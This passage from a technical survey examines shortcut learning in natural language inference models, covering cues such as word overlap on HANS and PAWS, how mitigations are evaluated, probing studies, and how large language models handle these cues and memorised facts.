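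The two eight-point gains would almost certainly appear again if the models were retrained, but the last gain is indistinguishable from zero. Averages over more runs can also mislead on the pairs where accuracy varies most between runs. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, learned-mixin without the penalty raised average accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 49.0% to 55.4% over eight runs. The standard deviation was 12 points, so the gain is about one standard error.

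Their untreated score of 49.0% is 21 points above the 28% average of the 100 runs. An average of eight runs should usually fall within about four points of that figure, so the training code or settings must have differed too. On HANS as a whole, the two untreated averages are 62.4% and about 57%, a difference almost as large as the gain from most mitigations. Comparing a treated model with somebody else's untreated one is therefore unreliable. The gain on HANS that Li and colleagues reported in 2025 probably has this weakness.

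Publishing only the best run isn't a good substitute for averaging all the runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 BERT-base models fine-tuned on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set.

### Report each label separately

On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, Clark and colleagues' reweighting raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 49.0% to 77.4%. But it lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 96.3% to 67.9%, so the average stayed at 72.7%.

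How often the model answered "entailment" helps show whether the mitigation worked. Before treatment, it gave that answer for 96.3% of the entailed pairs and 51.0% of the others, a gap of 45.3 points. After treatment, the figures were 67.9% and 22.6%, the same gap. The model answered "entailment" less often but was no better at distinguishing entailed pairs from the others.

A mitigation can reverse the cue, so that the model treats high overlap as a sign of "not entailed" or "not duplicate". A complete reversal scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as the original shortcut, but it can look like a success on an unbalanced one. In the Quora part of PAWS, for example, only 31.3% of pairs are duplicates. The first two rows below use the accuracies from *Mind the Trade-off*, and the third is a hypothetical model that calls every high-overlap pair "not duplicate".

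| Model | Duplicates | Non-duplicates | Overall on PAWS | Overall if half were duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 96.9% | 9.8% | 37.1% | 53.4% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| Cue reversed | 0% | 100% | 68.7% | 50.0% |

Anyone who ranked these models by their overall PAWS score would choose the model with the reversed shortcut. The product of experts did improve, but its gain of 19 points on PAWS shrinks to seven when the two labels count equally. The other 12 points come from answering "not duplicate" more often on a set where that is usually right.

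This problem also arose, on a larger scale, in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In the VQA-CP test, the usual answers to each type of question differ from those in the training data. For example, if "yes" is the common answer in training, it is rare in the test. For *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that ignores the picture, looks up the first few words of the question and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83.3% of the yes-or-no questions right, while the best published method they compared it with got 72.8%.

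The program scored only 55.4% on yes-or-no questions held back from the training data, while an ordinary model scored 79.5%. Most earlier studies had missed such losses because they retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary accuracy. A method that reverses the patterns in its training data does little harm when that data is balanced, because there is little to reverse. Researchers should therefore run both tests on the same trained model.

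### Find out how the researchers chose the settings

Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of learned-mixin's entropy penalty on the test set, which they called an important caveat. They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift from the training data, but their datasets had none. The penalty's strength matters, since their best values ranged from 0.005 on artificial cues to 2.0 on a reading-comprehension task. *Mind the Trade-off* reused the published value for MNLI without tuning it. With that value, learned-mixin gained 3.8 points on HANS, but when the researchers used it against hypothesis cues, it lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5%.

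Ordinary validation data can't replace the missing development set. Zhou and colleagues tracked BERT's scores on many test sets during training. Scores on SNLI and the two halves of MNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but they correlated only weakly with scores on challenge sets. So the checkpoint with the best MNLI score may do poorly on HANS.

Tuning on the challenge set has the opposite problem, because it rewards overcorrection. Teney and colleagues tested a penalty that discourages a model from giving the correct answer when it sees a random picture instead of the right one. (Belinkov and colleagues' random premises work similarly.) They then varied the penalty's weight:

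| Weight of the penalty | VQA-CP test | Questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 54.2% |

Tuning on the test set would lead to a weight of 12, but most of the extra gain comes from yes-or-no and number questions, where guessing can raise the score. On the remaining questions, a weight of 5 was better.

One partial remedy is to use a method with no settings of its own, such as confidence regularisation, although the researcher still has to design the bias-only model. Another is to split the challenge set. Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints using 80% of HANS and tested on the other 20%. This raised BERT's average from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation over ten runs hardly changed (1.57 and 1.51). Unless the split keeps whole templates apart, the two parts contain nearly the same sentences, so this is close to tuning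 on the test set.

A third option, which needs no challenge set, is to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label a model does worst on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this surprisingly effective in *Change is Hard*, where they compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. The result is promising for a cue like negation, the cue they used for MNLI. The method is less likely to work for full overlap, because MNLI has so few non-entailed pairs with full overlap that they barely affect the accuracy on any label.

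### Test on several sets

A model may improve on the cue a mitigation targets and get worse on everything else. Liu and colleagues, whose 2020 comparison covered three cues, tested each treated model on a wide range of NLI sets. The table shows the change in BERT-base's accuracy when they used a product of experts against one cue at a time. (One of the four general sets has a correlation instead of an accuracy.)

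| Test set | Untreated | Overlap treated | Hypothesis treated | Length treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | +7.2 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| SNLI, hard part | 72.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| MNLI pairs with misleading phrases | 73.9 | −3.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Pairs with misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | −1.2 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Lexical inference, mostly one word replaced | 85.6 | +2.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
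| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Four general NLI sets, average | 58.0 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −2.6 |

Each figure is the median of three runs, so a difference of a point or less means little. The overlap treatment helped on one other set, the pairs with a replaced word, which makes sense because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical and many pairs are contradictions. It didn't help with the hypothesis cues or on the general sets.

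Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that each treatment improved results on the sets it targeted. Treating hypothesis cues with the product slightly lowered accuracy on both sets aimed at those cues, while reweighting raised it by less than a point. The length treatment gained half a point on its own test but lost 4.3 points on HANS.

Other changes had broader benefits. Doubling the training data with machine-made paraphrases of the hypotheses raised BERT's HANS score by 2.7 points and its average over the challenge sets from 72.4% to 73.3%. Swapping premises and hypotheses raised that average to 73.6%, though HANS didn't improve. Training RoBERTa-base on four NLI datasets instead of MNLI alone raised its challenge-set average from 77.8% to 80.7% and its general average from 62.0 to 63.4. RoBERTa-large, trained only on MNLI with no mitigation, reached 81.5% and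 66.1 on the same two averages. When the choice of model is open, it therefore makes sense to compare a mitigated BERT with a better unmitigated model as well as with an unmitigated BERT.

### Look inside the model

All these checks use the model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, asked whether mitigation also removes the cue from the model's internal representation. They used a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property off another model's representations. The procedure for overlap in MNLI was:

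1. Fine-tune BERT, with or without a mitigation, and freeze it.
2. Collect every pair whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and add an equal number of other pairs.
3. Run each pair through BERT and keep the final vector for the front marker, which is what BERT's own classifier uses.
4. Train a linear probe to tell from that vector whether the pair has full overlap.

Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a probe with enough data may do well even if the property is hard to find. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels to someone who has the vectors. The probe trains on a small batch and predicts the next, and each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave it. The probe then trains on everything so far and predicts the batch after that. If it finds the property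 quickly, the total is short. Compression compares that total, $L$, with the cost of guessing among $K$ equally likely labels for $n$ pairs:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}.$$

With two labels, guessing takes one bit per pair, or 18,542 bits for the overlap training set. A compression of 3.2 reduces that to about 5,800 bits, and 4.8 reduces it to about 3,900.

| BERT model | Compression for overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
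|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation, weak learner | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT as weak learner | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and every mitigation made it even easier. Overlap became easier still to extract when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4. The effect seems fairly specific to overlap, because probes for nine general properties, such as tense and sentence length, changed little on average.

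They also report that the mitigations with the largest gains on challenge sets tended to make the cue most accessible. The evidence for this is weaker. Six of their seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. Contrary to this trend, two mitigations on SNLI improved HANS accuracy while making overlap harder to extract.

A probe shows that information is available in a representation, but not that the model's classifier uses it to choose a label. A model that handles HANS properly might well need to detect full overlap, since word order matters most in those pairs. A model that had learned to link the cue to the opposite label would also represent it clearly. The cue can therefore be easy to extract whether the model uses it well, badly or not at all, and distinguishing these cases requires edits that add or remove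 the cue while the correct label stays the same. Mendelson and Belinkov agree that more accessible cues aren't necessarily bad, but their result does rule out the idea that these methods work by removing the cue from the model's representations.

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) started with a BERT model already trained on MNLI and froze its weights. They then trained a score for each weight, using a focal loss with a weak learner, and set the weights with low scores to zero. The mask records which weights are set to zero, and removing it restores the original model.

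| BERT-base, five runs | MNLI | HANS | Entailed MNLI pairs with a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Mask trained with ordinary loss | 83.2% | 64.2% | 77.9% |
| Mask, weak learner with little data | 81.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| Retrained, same weak learner | 81.0% | 67.1% | 74.8% |
| Mask, hypothesis-only model | 82.9% | 64.3% | 79.0% |

Deleting weights worked about as well on HANS as retraining the whole model. The control with ordinary loss shows that about a third of the gain came from deletion alone. As the HANS score improved, performance on negation got worse, the same kind of tradeoff that Liu and colleagues found.

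The mask could have created the better behaviour instead of uncovering a better model that was already there, because choosing which of millions of weights to delete is itself a powerful form of training. Meissner and colleagues mention earlier work in which masks alone taught a pretrained model new tasks about as well as fine-tuning did. The other explanation, that the deleted weights contained the shortcut, fits the probing result, in which the cue stays in the representation and only its influence on the answer changes. Meissner and colleagues also report only average HANS scores, not one for each label.

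### An evaluation plan

Suppose a team wants to reduce BERT-base's reliance on word overlap in MNLI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ points at the 5% level, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each model, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. For non-entailed overlap pairs, with $s = 12$, a gain of 15 points takes ten runs and a gain of five takes about 90. Ten treated and ten untreated runs are a reasonable compromise.

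The team should finalise its settings before it looks at HANS, perhaps using MNLI validation pairs and a few hundred subject-object swaps made from MNLI sentences. It should then train all 20 models with the same code, keep every run, and apply criteria like these. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the team should write them down in advance.

| Test | What to report | What counts as failure |
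|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | mean and standard deviation | a loss of more than one point |
| HANS, each shortcut | accuracy on each label, with mean, standard deviation and lowest run | the average of the two labels rises by less than two standard errors, or entailed pairs lose more than a third of what the others gain |
| Entailed MNLI pairs with few shared words | accuracy | any clear loss, which would suggest a stronger reverse bias |
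| Hard part of MNLI, and entailed pairs with a negation | accuracy on each | a loss of more than two points on either |
| General sets such as RTE and SICK | accuracy on each | a clear loss on most of them |
| Rewrites that remove overlap but keep the label | average change in the probability of "entailment" | a change as large as in the untreated model |

Clark and colleagues' reweighting would fail on the second row, because its average on the overlap pairs didn't change. Min and colleagues' mixture of 405 added pairs does much better there, gaining 36 points on non-entailed overlap pairs and losing four on entailed ones.

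## Running the same tests on large language models

BERT learns both what "entailment" means and its shortcuts from a dataset's training pairs. A large language model can do the task without that training, by answering a prompt that contains the two sentences and a question, such as whether the first entails the second. If it relies on a cue, it may have learned it in pretraining, in later fine-tuning, or from examples in the prompt. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call a shortcut "acquired" if it comes from the examples in the prompt, and "instinctive" if the model already had it.

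The pretraining text may include the test pairs, so a right answer could come from memory. A prompted model may also prefer one answer regardless of the pair. On HANS, where every pair has high overlap, a general preference for "entailment" gives the same results as the overlap shortcut.

### Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents Shortcut Suite, the broadest early test. It has 3,000 MNLI pairs, 3,000 pairs for each of the three HANS heuristics, and three altered versions of the MNLI pairs. The negation version adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The position version adds a phrase such as "and red is red" five times in various places, and the style version rewrites the premise in biblical English. The table shows the results for three models given no examples in the prompt.

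| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 85.6% | 76.2% | 56.7% |
| HANS, overlap, entailed | 96.7% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 100.0% | 97.7% | 83.8% |
| HANS, subsequence, entailed | 95.8% | 88.6% | 58.6% |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 73.5% | 48.6% | 58.3% |
| HANS, constituent, entailed | 96.7% | 77.9% | 67.5% |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 80.0% | 47.2% | 40.2% |
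| Negation added | 54.3% | 53.1% | 39.8% |
| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 43.3% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-4 correctly rejected every non-entailed overlap pair, a category on which BERT averaged 28% accuracy over 100 training runs, but it classified about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs as entailed. In a typical non-entailed subsequence pair, the premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The professor recommended the bankers". When Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro to reason step by step about that pair, it wrote that the two sentences were syntactically identical.

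The fall to 54.3% on the negation test is harder to interpret. GPT-4 did answer "contradiction" more often, as it would if it relied on the negation cue. But it also lost 18 points on the position test, which adds phrases with no negation, so a good part of the 31-point drop could be because the altered text is strange. Some of the added phrases also aren't truisms. A careful reader could well refuse to say that a premise about something else entails "and history never change". Human scores on the altered pairs would help separate these explanations.

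The suite also includes duplicate-question detection. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on QQP and 64.2% on PAWS, whereas BERT trained on QQP scores about 91% and 34%. GPT-4 probably scores lower than BERT on QQP because a short prompt doesn't convey what Quora counts as a duplicate, which BERT learns from fine-tuning.

### Do larger models rely on cues more?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Their results for the three sizes of LLaMA-2 only partly support this. The HANS columns below show averages over the three heuristics.

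| Prompt | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 7 billion | 42.1% | 70.1% | 37.3% |
| No examples | 13 billion | 54.3% | 98.2% | 16.3% |
| No examples | 70 billion | 57.7% | 68.8% | 43.1% |
| Three examples | 7 billion | 40.2% | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| Three examples | 13 billion | 59.1% | 92.4% | 24.3% |
| Three examples | 70 billion | 57.8% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
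| Three examples with reasoning | 7 billion | 43.8% | 70.9% | 38.2% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 13 billion | 60.6% | 65.7% | 40.3% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 70 billion | 70.9% | 75.0% | 52.9% |

With three plain examples, the larger models did much worse on non-entailed pairs. Without examples, the middle-sized model did worst and the largest did best, which doesn't fit the claim. With examples and written reasoning, accuracy rose with size, in line with the exception that Yuan and colleagues make for step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model is also a poor baseline, because it scored about 40% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. Guessing among three labels would get 67% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, so the model's 56% doesn't show that it resists the overlap cue.

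LLaMA-3's results were also mixed. Without examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on non-entailed overlap pairs (96.8% against 89.2%) but much lower on non-entailed constituent pairs (11.1% against 40.1%).

The examples in the prompt also had a large effect. Three random MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 60.8% to 23.8% and raised it on entailed ones from 65.2% to 93.8%. Three examples are too few to establish a statistical link between overlap and entailment, so they probably made the model more likely to answer "entailment" in general. With three examples, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the entailed HANS pairs right and none of the others, and it scored 35.6% on MNLI, about what a model would get by always answering "entailment".

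When the examples came from the challenge sets instead, GPT-3.5 scored 83.4% on entailed HANS pairs and 60.5% on non-entailed pairs. Its average score across the two labels was higher than with no examples for all three heuristics. Yuan and colleagues describe the result as still worse than using no examples, which is true of two of the non-entailed categories.

Gains from step-by-step reasoning need the same check. Yuan and colleagues highlight that such reasoning raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on non-entailed constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7%. Its accuracy on entailed constituent pairs, however, fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. With or without this reasoning, the model was slightly more likely to answer "entailment" for a non-entailed pair than for an entailed one. GPT-4's gain on the non-entailed constituent pairs, from 80% to 94%, was real because its accuracy on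 the entailed ones fell by less than a point. But reasoning lowered its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

### Answering from memory

Facts learned in pretraining can also act as a cue. Attestation bias is the tendency to label a hypothesis as entailed because the model has learned that it is true, whatever the premise says. McKenna, Li and colleagues studied this bias in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the two sentences in each pair mention the same two things but state different relations between them. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but not the other way round.

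To find out what a model recalled, they asked it whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it the premise. They then replaced what each premise said with something unrelated about the same things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". After the change, "entailment" should nearly always be wrong. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to give that wrong answer when they had called the hypothesis true. (About one in ten of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so the exact ratios are a little uncertain.)

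In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the relation between the sentences and changed the names. GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rarely mentioned real names and 55.3% with often mentioned ones. The correct labels stayed the same, so the model must have been using the names. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

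This bias can severely affect scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory would give the correct label and 10.8 on pairs where it would give the wrong one. The comparison shows the bias at its worst, because the second group contains only pairs on which memory is misleading. Such pairs do come up in practice. For example, someone who asks whether a company's rulebook allows something wants an answer based on that rulebook, not on what rulebooks usually allow.

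All three models are old, and newer evidence from a related task is more encouraging. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared each answer with both the argument's validity and the believability of its conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the best, agreed with validity on 99.5% of its answers and with believability on 51.6%. The second figure is what one would expect from a model that follows the premises and ignores whether the conclusion sounds true, although the study treats it as a weakness. Syllogisms have a fixed form that makes the task easier to recognise, so the result may not carry over to ordinary sentence pairs.

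### Word frequency

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that doesn't depend on knowing the facts. Models were more likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the hypothesis had wording more common in English than the premise's. With names replaced by placeholders, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to make this mistake when the hypothesis had the more common wording as when the premise did.

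The cue works because it partly tracks real entailment, which often runs from a specific statement to a more general one. For example, whispering to a friend entails talking to that friend, but not the reverse. General words fit more situations, so people use them more often. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, checked this with verbs from WordNet, a dictionary that links specific words to general ones. The general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones.

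Unlike "nobody is" in SNLI, this cue would be useful in almost any text. Following it gives the right answer for "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" and "Whiskey contains alcohol", whichever is the premise, because the rarer phrase is also the more specific one. It gives the wrong answer when the hypothesis replaces a common verb in the premise with a rare paraphrase.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how fine-tuning affects this bias. They trained four models on pairs from entailment graphs, which record what one statement about two things implies about them. The pairs are deliberately counterfactual, so remembering facts should help less. They tested the models on Levy/Holt, split by whether frequency pointed to the correct label. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure how well a model's confidence separates the two labels across all thresholds.

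| Model | Cue-consistent, before | Cue-consistent, after | Cue-conflicting, before | Cue-conflicting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

For the three smaller models, nearly all the improvement from fine-tuning was on pairs where frequency already gave the right answer. An overall score would have made the training look like a clear success. These figures can't rule out that the models also learned something about entailment itself, but that the stronger bias cancelled out the gain on cue-conflicting pairs. LLaMA-3-70B hardly changed on either group, so the evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the bias comes from the smaller models.

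How skewed the training data is also matters. In the entailed pairs from the entailment graphs, hypothesis verbs are nearly six times as frequent as premise verbs, but in MNLI's entailed pairs the difference is only about 5%.

### HANS in 2025 and 2026

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o without giving it examples, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. The paper's fine-tuned BERT averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS over ten runs. Giving GPT-4o a text diagram of each sentence's meaning, which sets out who did what to whom, raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o answered "not entailed" more often, which helps on HANS even if the model understands the sentences no better.

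Fine-tuning a language model on MNLI brings back the pattern seen in BERT. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a small part of MNLI, with and without their own mitigation.

| Model | Training | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
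| LLaMA 3.1 8B | with mitigation | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | with mitigation | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

These models have over 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base and score about eight points higher on MNLI, yet they still label more than half of the non-entailed HANS pairs as entailment. The closest comparison without fine-tuning is LLaMA-3-8B in Shortcut Suite, which averaged 83.9% on entailed pairs and 59.2% on non-entailed pairs. The average across the two labels is about 70% with or without fine-tuning, although MNLI accuracy is 92% with it and 62% without. LLaMA 3 and 3.1 are different releases, so the comparison is only suggestive, but fine-tuning seems to have taught the model MNLI's labels and made it more likely to predict "entailment" when overlap is high.

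The mitigation states the intended rule and the shortcut in plain language. Each pair appears in training by itself, after a description of the right approach, and after a description of the misleading one. The loss is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-),$$

where $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses on the correct label in those three settings. The minus sign discourages the model from reaching the correct label by way of the misleading rule. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by eight points for LLaMA and five for Qwen, with little loss elsewhere. The gains are modest, and someone has to know the shortcut in order to describe it.

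### Have the models seen the test?

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model's training data may well include it. *Lost in Inference* searched the pretraining data of two models built for the study for eight-token sequences that also appear in test items. It then compared each model's score on the whole test set with its score on the items that had little or no such overlap, and found almost no difference. Many items did overlap, but probably because the pretraining data included the public texts their premises come from, not because it included MNLI itself.

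Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, approached the question from the other side in November 2026. They removed every noun from the test pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to label, and measured how much of a model's accuracy survived. Their score is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c},$$

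where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. A three-label model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47%. A model could score well without nouns because it remembers the original pair, or because cues such as "not" are still there.

To tell these apart, they also made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the known cues. The table gives results for six of the eight models they tested.

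| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, kept | ANLI, intact | ANLI, kept | New MNLI-style pairs, kept | New cue-free pairs, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
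| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

The models can't have memorised the new pairs, yet they kept about as much accuracy on the MNLI-style ones as on MNLI itself, or more. All eight kept less on the cue-free pairs. When the researchers instead left only the nouns and verbs, removing words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more accuracy on the cue-free pairs than on the MNLI-style ones. Qwen kept 71% on the cue-free pairs and 49% on the MNLI-style ones.

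Exposure to the text made no visible difference. In 80 comparisons, MNLI and ANLI items whose premises occurred in a public pretraining corpus were set against items whose premises didn't. Seven comparisons showed a significant gap, where about four would be expected by chance, and the gaps went in both directions.

This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, though the new pairs have weaknesses. A single volunteer checked most of them, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, and text written by language models can contain strong cues of its own, as Proebsting and Poliak found. All eight models were tested on the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments would be. For DeepSeek, the difference between the two styles is only four points.

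The experiment also doesn't establish that these models rely on cues when the sentences are intact. Removing the nouns leaves a model with little besides the cues to base its answer on, so a model that guesses well will use them. On the intact cue-free pairs, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they could label those pairs without the usual cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accordingly interpret their results as showing more about MNLI than about the models.

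### What NLI benchmarks still measure

Developers of language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* tested six pretrained models without instruction tuning and argued in 2024 that the benchmarks were still useful. When given no examples, the models did poorly on most of the benchmarks, but with a few examples the scores separated large models from small ones. ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool earlier models, was the hardest, and no model exceeded 70% on its third round. Grok 4.7 scored 77.9% on ANLI in 2026, but that is an average over all three rounds, so it isn't directly comparable.

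MNLI leaves less room for improvement. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI's label is neutral, but 66 of 100 people chose entailment, as the model did. In a set of especially difficult MNLI pairs with 100 human labels each, the majority label differed from the original on 32% of the pairs. Using the majority label raised the model's score from 64.0% to 69.7%. Small differences between strong models on MNLI may therefore reflect how well they predict the original annotators' choices.

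The prompt matters as well. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI in the 2025 experiments with meaning diagrams and 81.5% in the 2026 experiments with missing nouns. Each study used one prompt template per task, and the 9.5-point gap between the scores is larger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to the models. Part of the gap may come from a bias toward particular answers. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs and kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. Subtracting each answer's average score before choosing a label raised the share kept to 49%.

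There appear to be no published results on HANS, PAWS or FEVER-Symmetric for the leading models of late 2026, including those that reason before answering. The closest are Grok 4.7's results, which cover 400 items per task and none of these challenge sets. Scores for GPT-4 or Llama-2 are not a substitute. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that language models do well on familiar NLI data and that their performance drops quickly on other data. However, the NLI experiments he cites used BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, along with Llama-2 and Mistral. In one of those experiments, RoBERTa lost only about two points when the subject area changed.
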